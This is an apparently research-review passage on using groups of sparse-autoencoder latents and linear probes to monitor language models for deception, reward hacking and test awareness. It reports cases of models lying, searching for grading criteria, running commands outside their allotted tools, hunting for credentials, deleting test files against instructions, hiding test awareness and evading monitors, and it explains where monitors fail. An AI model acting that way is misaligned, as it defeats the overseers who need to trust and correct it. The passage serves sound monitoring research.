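Removing members one at a time can make every member of a group look unnecessary. Suppose two latents are both active whenever the concept is present, each adds 1 along the concept's direction, and later layers respond fully if the total is at least 0.5. Removing either latent leaves a total of 1, so later layers still respond fully.

| Latents removed | Total along the direction | "Any member" rule | Response of later layers |
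|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Detects the concept | Full |
| First | 1 | Detects the concept | Full |
| Second | 1 | Detects the concept | Full |
| Both | 0 | Misses the concept | None |

If removing either of two latents alone has no effect but removing both eliminates the response, whether the group should include both depends on its purpose. A detector needs only one, so the second adds unnecessary complexity, but removing the concept from the model requires both.

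*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several meanings of "unimportant" that this example mixes. A variable can be unrelated to the outcome, add no information beyond the other variables, be omitted without changing the best possible prediction, or have no causal effect. Each latent in the table is strongly related to the concept but adds no information once the other is known.

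A latent that is no use for detecting a concept by itself can still improve a group. The time latent described earlier was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". Adding a latent for political words with a negative weight could cancel those false detections, but a method that ranks latents by their individual association with the concept would leave it out.

Absorption is easier to test. In the two-feature example, removing the child latent from the group lowers recall from 100% to 80%, and removing the parent lowers it to 20%. Removing one latent at a time is enough here because the two cover separate cases, but in general researchers also need to remove several at once.

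### What an adjective does to a noun's latents

Representing a concept by a fixed group of latents assumes that those latents stay active when the context changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on 200 nouns and phrases such as "yellow shovel". If latents combined like items in a bag, adding "yellow" to "shovel" would add latents for the colour and keep those for the shovel. SAEs trained on synthetic features mostly behaved this way.

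In real models, adding adjectives to a sentence turned off many of the latents active on its noun. Bolik and colleagues recorded the latents active on the noun in "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives and counted how many of those latents were inactive on the same noun. Typically, 20% to 60% became inactive. With one adjective, the loss approached about 50% in the deeper layers, and with five it was roughly 20 percentage points higher. The first adjective usually caused the largest drop.

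No single cause explains these losses. A top-k SAE must switch off some latents to make room for new ones, but other SAE designs lost latents too. Matryoshka SAEs should have less absorption, yet they showed the same overall pattern. Adding random latent directions to the activation switched off a similar share of latents in some layers of the Gemma models, but didn't reproduce the increase with depth. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself.

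A fixed group could miss a concept when the wording changes but the concept doesn't. Suppose a group has four equally active members, and a change in wording gives each an independent 50% chance of switching off. A rule that detects the concept when any member is active still catches 94% of cases. A rule that requires the members' summed activation to reach half its usual total needs two active members and catches 69%. If the members all switch off together, both rules catch only 50%. Researchers should choose members using varied phrases and test the group on phrases with different modifiers.

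The study doesn't measure this failure directly, because it counted every latent active on the noun, not just those chosen for a concept. Some of the latents that switch off may do so correctly. For example, a latent for words right after "a" should be active on "shovel" in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel". Bolik and colleagues also caution that paraphrasing may have different effects from adding adjectives.

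A second test used categories from classic psychology experiments, such as birds. The similarity of two words was measured by the overlap between their sets of active latents. The words were clustered by this similarity, and the clusters were scored against the human categories, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For comparison, the same words were also clustered by the cosine similarity of the model's activation vectors.

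With the best layer and dictionary chosen for each model, activation vectors scored higher than latent sets in five of eight models. The widest gap was in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.43 against 0.30. Latent sets scored slightly higher in the three largest Gemma models, which had six dictionaries to choose from. Neither method reliably matched people's judgements of how typical a member is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The set of all active latents is thus no closer to human categories than the activations it came from, although a group chosen for one category could still do better.

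### Dominant and redundant latents

A readout that weights latents by their activation depends most on the strongest ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that these tend to be slightly harder to interpret than the rest. Their Atomic Interpretable Unit framework starts from the purpose of an SAE, which they take to be a set of units for explaining a model's behaviour. From this they derive five criteria:

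- Each concept has only one unit.
- The units cover all the concepts.
- Each unit stands for only one concept.
- No unit is permanently inactive.
- Few units are active on any one input.

A latent's dominance is its average share of the total activation. In the test, a language model received a latent's description and three texts with low, medium and high activation, and had to rank the texts by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven SAE designs, including JumpReLU. But an average over all latents hides the gap, and an error in a dominant latent affects a large part of any explanation that uses that latent.

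Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as active latents overall. Two latents counted as near-duplicates if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7.

Latents with similar decoder directions can activate on different words. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", though their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding.

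This pair of latents is a defect under the framework's first criterion. If the units are groups instead of single latents, the pair is a good candidate for one group, because the first latent alone would miss 50 of the 366 places where at least one of the two is active. The criterion then applies to groups, so two separate groups for the same concept would count as redundant.

### Random models and random dictionaries

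SAE latents from untrained networks can also get good labels and detection scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels predicted latent activity about equally well for the trained and random models. The difference was clearer in the smallest models.

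Even a random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find an easily labeled latent for that word. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance. The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained models' latents responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

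A group defined by words can detect its concept even if the model has learned nothing about it. For example, seven latents from a random model, one for each day of the week, could detect weekday names almost perfectly. Anyone who claims that a group reflects something the model learned should therefore use the same method to build a second group from a randomised copy of the model. If the second group detects the concept equally well, the detection depends only on the words in the text. Removing the group's latents together can provide better evidence, because it tests whether the trained model uses them.

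Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder directions. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or above. This third version scored close to ordinary SAEs on automatic labelling (0.87 versus 0.90), detecting a concept with one latent (0.69 versus 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 versus 0.72). Across all three versions and every setting tested, the gap from ordinary SAEs in one-latent detection was at most 0.07.

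The third version is less random than it sounds because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The main latent for "starts with S" was about that close to its probe. Fully frozen decoders are a stricter control. In some settings they matched trained SAEs on detection, with both scoring 0.70. On targeted edits, they scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. Editing therefore distinguished learned directions from random ones better than detection did.

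Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary inflates detection scores, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match any concept by chance. Searching for groups makes this worse, because there are far more possible groups than latents. A fair baseline should use the same labels to search a frozen dictionary for a group of the same size.

### Probes and neurons as alternatives

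A linear probe is the simplest alternative to a group. It uses the whole activation vector, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it doesn't depend on individual features that may stop firing when someone adds an adjective. If the concept has a single direction and labels are plentiful, a group adds little as a detector. A group can do better when no single direction works, as with weekdays arranged on a circle centred on zero. People can also inspect a group's members and remove, for example, one that responds to legal writing, whereas a probe combines everything into one set of weights.

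Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary, choose its size or match units across dictionary seeds. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If so, a single neuron might replace a group of latents for some concepts.

The alternative is often a group of neurons. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model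 still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

Groups of neurons would need the same tests as groups of latents. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that contributes the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name, so a search by activating texts could miss this neuron, much as a search by label misses the latent for "short". The second part of their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels.

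Given these alternatives, a group is worth its extra complexity for detection only if it beats both the best single latent and a probe trained on the same labels when tested on new kinds of cases at the same false-positive rate. For explanation or editing, it is worth using only if removing its members together has a specific effect that removing any one of them does not.

### Are concept boundaries found or chosen?

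Whether a group passes these tests also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the concept. The two latents in the sharding example form one group if the concept is "determiner" and two if the concepts are "definite article" and "possessive". Similarly, Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one job depends on whether one counts closely related idioms in two languages as the same thing. Tigges and colleagues add that responses that look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once researchers understand their role in the model.

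Researchers choose the label, but they need experiments to test whether the model treats the cases alike. Zhang and Wang's intervention is evidence that the two determiner latents have similar effects, at least for the prompts and target word they tested. Researchers can also compare proposed boundaries by checking which one best predicts where an intervention will have the same effect. Several boundaries may predict this well, since a model can represent both a general feature and its more specific children.

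Some useful concepts may not match any distinction the model makes. A legal category, for example, can combine cases that the model represents separately. A group can still detect the category if it includes latents for each kind of case, and recall and precision are the right tests for such a group. Removing the whole group would affect several features that only the researcher has joined, so the result would not show that the model has a single representation of the category.

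## Monitoring safety-relevant concepts

A monitor computes a score from a model's activations while the model works, and flags messages that may involve deception, harmful intent or awareness of being tested, which the text alone may not reveal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The card treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Activations could reveal what the text leaves out, but true cases are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections.

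### Defining a true case

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) distinguishes wrong answers from deceptive ones, which conflict with what the model itself represents as true. A deception monitor should therefore ignore honest mistakes, and it should also ignore a model summarising a spy novel. A definition of harmful intent has to specify whether the intent belongs to the user, the model or a fictional character. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) distinguishes between awareness of being tested that the model mentions in its output and awareness that only its activations suggest.

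A monitor built on one latent can miss a whole subtype of a concept such as deception. For example, a latent for false statements may be inactive when the model deceives by leaving something out. Absorption can also create exceptions within a subtype. A latent specific to financial reports may carry the deception direction there, while the general latent stays inactive. If the team retrains the dictionary, the new one may have no counterpart to the monitor's latent, as was the case for most latents in Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two large dictionaries.

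### False alarms in a million messages

Suppose a company monitors a million messages, of which 100 are deceptive. A single latent is active on 60% of the deceptive messages and on 0.1% of the others. It catches 60 cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 18 is correct.

Now suppose a group has 20 such latents, any one of which can trigger an alarm, and their false activations are independent. The chance that at least one is active on an honest message is $1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 1.98\%$, which gives about 19,800 false alarms. If the group catches 90 cases, only one alarm in about 220 is correct, and each of the 30 extra detections costs more than 600 extra false alarms. (If the misses were independent too, the group would catch nearly all 100 cases. The figure of 90 assumes that ten cases are of a kind that no member detects.)

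The same 20 latents give very different results under other rules.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| One latent is active | 1,000 | 60 |
| Any of 20 is active | 19,800 | 90 |
| At least two of 20 are active | 190 | Those that activate two or more members |
| Any of 20 passes a higher threshold | 1,000 | Those that activate a member strongly |

Requiring two active members removes 99% of the group's false alarms, but it works poorly if the members cover separate cases, as absorbing latents do. A higher threshold has to cut each latent's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.005%.

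The number of false alarms also depends on how much the latents' errors overlap. If all 20 latents are falsely active on the same 1,000 messages, perhaps stories about liars, then both the "any member" rule and the "two members" rule raise 1,000 false alarms. A team can measure the total only by running the whole group on ordinary messages, because the members' separate error rates do not determine it.

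Text length has a similar effect when the monitor uses a latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. If a latent is falsely active on one token in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a message of 100 tokens and about 9.5% for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. A threshold that works for chat messages may therefore be useless for long agent sessions.

Many false alarms can be acceptable if a second check is easy to run. Suppose a language model reviews every alarm, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones. People then review about 86 true cases and 198 false alarms from the "any member" group, compared with 57 true cases and 10 false alarms from the single latent.

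### Latents labelled "deception"

These calculations assume that each latent responds to the model's own deception, which can't be established from a label. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which the model is secretly the leader of one team. Other players ask which team it belongs to, and it is more likely to win if it lies. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

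They then examined Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". These latents were inactive during most of the lies, as were latents labelled for falsehoods in political speech and misinformation in the news. Only a latent labelled for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The other labels may still be accurate, since a latent can respond to stories about betrayal without responding when the model itself lies. A group built by searching the labels for "deception" would contain the latents that were mostly inactive and might leave out the one for secrecy.

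DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by weakening or strengthening latents with deception-related labels. They tried more than 100, and the model kept lying. They could stop the model from mentioning bananas by doing the same with a latent for bananas, so the method worked for at least some concepts. The samples were small, at 2 to 30 games per model.

They had more success when they ignored labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about trading on inside information and compared latent activations between prompts that led it to trade and prompts that led it to refuse. The two sets formed visibly separate clusters. However, the latents that differed most in one of the two SAEs concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These latents may only reflect how closely a prompt relates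 to carrying out a trade. Cluster plots also don't give a false-alarm rate on new prompts.

Another common way to find latents is to compare examples that have a property with examples that lack it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that this method might select for reasoning. When they inserted a few tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning, 45% to 90% of the latents activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A latent chosen the same way for deception might respond mainly to words such as "secretly". It would then flag harmless text that uses those words and miss lies that don't.

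### Rare latents and paraphrases

A useful latent should also stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using pairs of texts with the same meaning. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the limit on active latents. Sensitivity here is the share of cases in which a latent active on the original text is also active on the paraphrase.

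| Value of $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a narrow cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a team that chose its SAE by reconstruction error would choose the one with the least reliable rare latents.

The last column suggests why. A cutoff is narrow if the scores of the last latent kept and the first one dropped differ by less than 0.01. With a large $k$, many latents have scores close to the cutoff, and a small change in wording can reorder them. One rare latent ranked 128th on the original text, just inside the limit, and 155th on the paraphrase. In one SAE, the activations nearest the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those farthest from it.

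Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that a larger $k$ helped dictionaries keep their general latents. This result concerns different latents from the previous one, so the two need not conflict. In GPT-2, the most common latents still had a high sensitivity of 0.956 in the largest dictionary with the largest $k$. A larger $k$ might therefore help a group's parent latent but make its rare members less reliable.

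Some of the measured decline may not matter for monitoring. A larger $k$ admits more weak activations, which disappear easily but would not trigger a monitor with a high threshold anyway. Some latents may also switch off correctly, as in Bolik and colleagues' test with adjectives. But "rare" in this study means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, whereas deception occurs in 0.01% of messages in the million-message example. Huang and colleagues had too few examples to measure latents that rare.

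They also added a training penalty to keep latents that are active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. The penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to design it. The gain was under two percentage points on a Qwen model, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B, so the penalty isn't yet a general solution.

### Topic monitoring

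Groups of latents do work as running monitors for an easier kind of concept. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built detectors that label each token of a response with one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare. They used a language model to write 10,000 conversations, most covering several topics. They kept 150 of the 16,384 latents at each of ten layers of Gemma 3. A small neural network then assigned each token a topic, using the activations of these 1,500 latents on that token and earlier ones.

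The choice of latents had a large effect. One detector for the 4-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 87.4% when it used the latents with the highest total activation, and 96.4% when it used the same number of latents whose activity differed most between topics. The difference was greater on responses that Gemma wrote itself, where the share of tokens that the detector assigned to a topic the user had asked about rose from 69% to 95%.

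Detectors trained directly on Gemma's activations were about as accurate as those trained on SAE latents, but using the SAE made the detectors smaller. Detectors that used a fixed set of latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those that used the larger model's raw activations.

These results may not carry over to deception, partly because a topic is usually visible in the words. The seven topics were also about equally common, so the scores are weak evidence of how precise a detector would be when one message in 10,000 is a true case. Finally, the detectors had no label for "none of these", the category that almost every message a deception monitor processes belongs in. When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk, the detectors mostly labelled them as general news, and one detector's precision for that topic fell from 84% to 61%.

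### Comparisons with linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents for Gemma 2 9B with classifiers trained on the model's own activations. Much of the later debate starts from this comparison. According to Peng and colleagues' position paper on discovering unknowns, the study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, and the SAE classifiers did not outperform the others, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

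Another 2025 study, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. An SAE detected them less well than four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest that such results occur because an SAE loses information when it reconstructs the activations.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Mallagundla and Patel cite Google DeepMind work in which SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of text. They also cite a system at Rakuten in which SAE probes trained on synthetic data detected personal information in real traffic better than other probes did. Whether SAE probes do better may therefore depend on how the training examples differ from the messages the monitor will process.

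Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE latents and ordinary activations of Gemma 2 27B detected deception similarly well. The performance of both depended heavily on which lies were in the training data. The table shows how well an ordinary linear probe on another model, Mistral Small 3.1, detected four kinds of lie that differed from its training examples. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows results for a probe trained on half the examples of the same kind of lie and tested on the rest.

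| Kind of lie | Probe at an early layer | Probe at a later layer | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a false answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe usually gives honest answers a higher deception score than lies. At the standard threshold it detects at most 1% of these lies, compared with 99% of the lies in the first row at the later layer. The final column suggests that the activations contain the missing information and that the probe needs training examples of the right kind. However, the probe in that column also has the advantage of using activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. A linear probe, like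 a single latent, can therefore miss a whole subtype.

The same variation explains why published results differ so much. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, a probe would catch nearly all 100 cases in the million-message example and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It would outperform the hypothetical group of 20 latents, but only if the company's messages resemble the test data.

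### OpenAI's persona latents

Laboratories have used SAE latents more to investigate models than to run permanent monitors. OpenAI used them to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. According to *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), the researchers began by comparing the model before and after this training and selecting the latents whose activations changed most. They then tested how steering with these latents, by adding or subtracting their decoder directions, affected the model's behaviour.

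In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported several latents in GPT-4o for misaligned personas. The one with the strongest influence, for a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and steering with it could make misalignment worse or better.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined latents that had become less active. Several were for answering questions and giving advice, which fits the model's original role as a helpful assistant. Steering with the latent whose activity had fallen most reduced the misalignment score to below 1%, more than any other latent did. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicated the original work in small Llama and Qwen models, where it found latents for villains and gaslighting.

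OpenAI found sets of latents but drew its main conclusions from the strongest latent in each. Steering gives good evidence that a latent affects behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the set would raise false alarms on ordinary messages, or whether the weaker latents would detect cases that the strongest one misses.

### Anthropic's monitoring of training

Anthropic used SAE latents as one of several tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used them more like a monitor. Researchers generated pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for concepts including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and awareness of evaluation, and added other latents that had stood out in earlier investigations.

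They then sampled transcripts from training, recorded each latent's highest activation, and flagged a transcript if any of these values was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. This threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent, and 20 latents that activate independently would together flag about 18%, so the later filtering was essential. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline removed clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining clusters.

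In one flagged transcript, the model searched its file system for the criteria that would determine its score while a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model opened an application finder to run commands outside the tools it had been given, and latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active. Anthropic presents these as case studies, so they show that latents can help reviewers find real problems but don't measure what share of problems the latents reveal.

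Steering gave less straightforward results in Anthropic's work than in OpenAI's. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening a latent for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour, apparently because the model no longer considered the idea. Strengthening the latent also reduced it, because the model recognised the action as unsafe and refused. Testing only one direction would have given a misleading picture of the latent's role. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training, so a check on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

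Anthropic relied mainly on two other tools to detect the model's awareness of being tested. One was a probe computed from the average difference in activations between prompts that present a situation as a test and similar prompts that don't. The other was an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate of unmentioned awareness was about 0.3%. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, which can invent details, so neither provides a reliable set of true cases.

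To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of Mythos Preview, representing being tested, being monitored and behaving differently under observation. It had done similar experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Suppressing the directions moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits, mainly cooperation with human misuse. Random directions had smaller or insignificant effects. This is evidence that the three directions affect behaviour, though the researchers suppressed each separately and derived them from prompts instead of SAE latents.

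### Discovery and detection

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona by looking at which latents had changed, without specifying the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery. In their account, the negative results on SAEs come from tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, while the positive results come from tasks where the researcher has to discover it, such as finding what makes people click on a headline.

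Bhalla and colleagues used SAE latents to look for unwanted behaviors a model might learn from Dolci, a public preference dataset, before training on it. Among other problems, they found that the dataset would make it easier to persuade the model to break its safety rules, a risk no one had to propose in advance.

On this view, a laboratory that already has a definition of deception and labelled examples should train a probe. The main objection is that no laboratory has labelled examples of every kind of deception. Moustafa and colleagues' results show how badly a probe can do on a kind that was not in its training data. A group of latents could reveal these failures if some of its members are active on lies that the probe misses.

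After comparing the two sets of alarms, researchers could find those lies more efficiently by reviewing each latent's alarms separately. Suppose the probe catches 80 of the 100 deceptive messages and the group catches 12 of the remaining 20. Those 12 are spread among nearly 20,000 alarms, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none. But if one latent accounts for 10 of the 12 and has 1,000 false alarms, a random sample of 300 of its alarms should contain about three of the missed lies. Researchers could then collect more examples of that kind and retrain the probe.

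In this arrangement, the group finds the new subtype and the probe detects it, which supports Peng and colleagues' distinction more than it challenges it. Peng and colleagues also accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts, especially where cost matters. No one appears to have tested whether groups of latents reveal deception that a probe misses. A group would be less likely to do so if researchers chose its latents using the same labelled examples they used to train the probe.

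*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into text, which Anthropic developed partly because the output of SAEs is hard to interpret. The text could suggest subtypes of a concept that an SAE dictionary has no latent for.

### When no latent is active

An episode from the Mythos Preview card shows how hard it is to interpret a group of features that stays inactive. The model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The activation verbaliser mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no active latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE may have been too small to learn the relevant latent.

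In the other episode, the model wrote a database search that was too broad and returned an answer it had been told not to look at. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the mistake was accidental. That inference is stronger than it would have been in the file-deletion case, because latents for cheating became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared, so they could respond in that context.

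How strongly an inactive group indicates that a concept is absent therefore depends on the group's recall for the kind of case in question. In the million-message example, a random message has a 100 in a million chance of being deceptive. If the group has 90% recall and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 10 in a million. But suppose half of all deceptive messages are of a kind that the group never detects, so that the absence of an alarm is no evidence against that kind. If the group has 90% recall on the other half, the chance falls only to about 56 in a million.

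Small tests can also make recall look better than it is. If a group detects all 30 known cases of one kind, its true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the group raises no alarms in a million messages, the monitor is most likely faulty, because ordinary false activations should have produced thousands of alarms.

Seth and Sankarapu similarly note that a model that hides a property during a behavioural evaluation can produce the same results as a model that never had it. Monitoring activations might distinguish the two, but only if the monitor has detected that property in models known to have it.

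### What a monitoring report should disclose

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. For a monitor based on a group of latents, avoiding both problems would require a report to include:

- the definition of the concept, the kinds of case tested and the known kinds not tested
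- the model version, the layer, and the dictionary's size, sparsity setting and training seed
- the group's full definition, from its members to its threshold
- recall for each kind of case, with the number of cases behind each figure
- the false-alarm rate of the whole group on ordinary messages, and the number of alarms this implies at the expected volume
- results for the best single latent and for a linear probe trained on the same labels, at the same false-alarm rate
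- the share of alarms that people or models reviewed, and how they selected them

An outside auditor may need access to the model's activations to check these figures, but Seth and Sankarapu note that independent evaluators often lack that access.

A monitor's performance figures no longer apply once the model or dictionary changes. Before replacing a monitor, a team can run the old and new versions on the same labelled cases and ordinary messages. The team should report which kinds of case the new version no longer detects, even if overall recall is unchanged.
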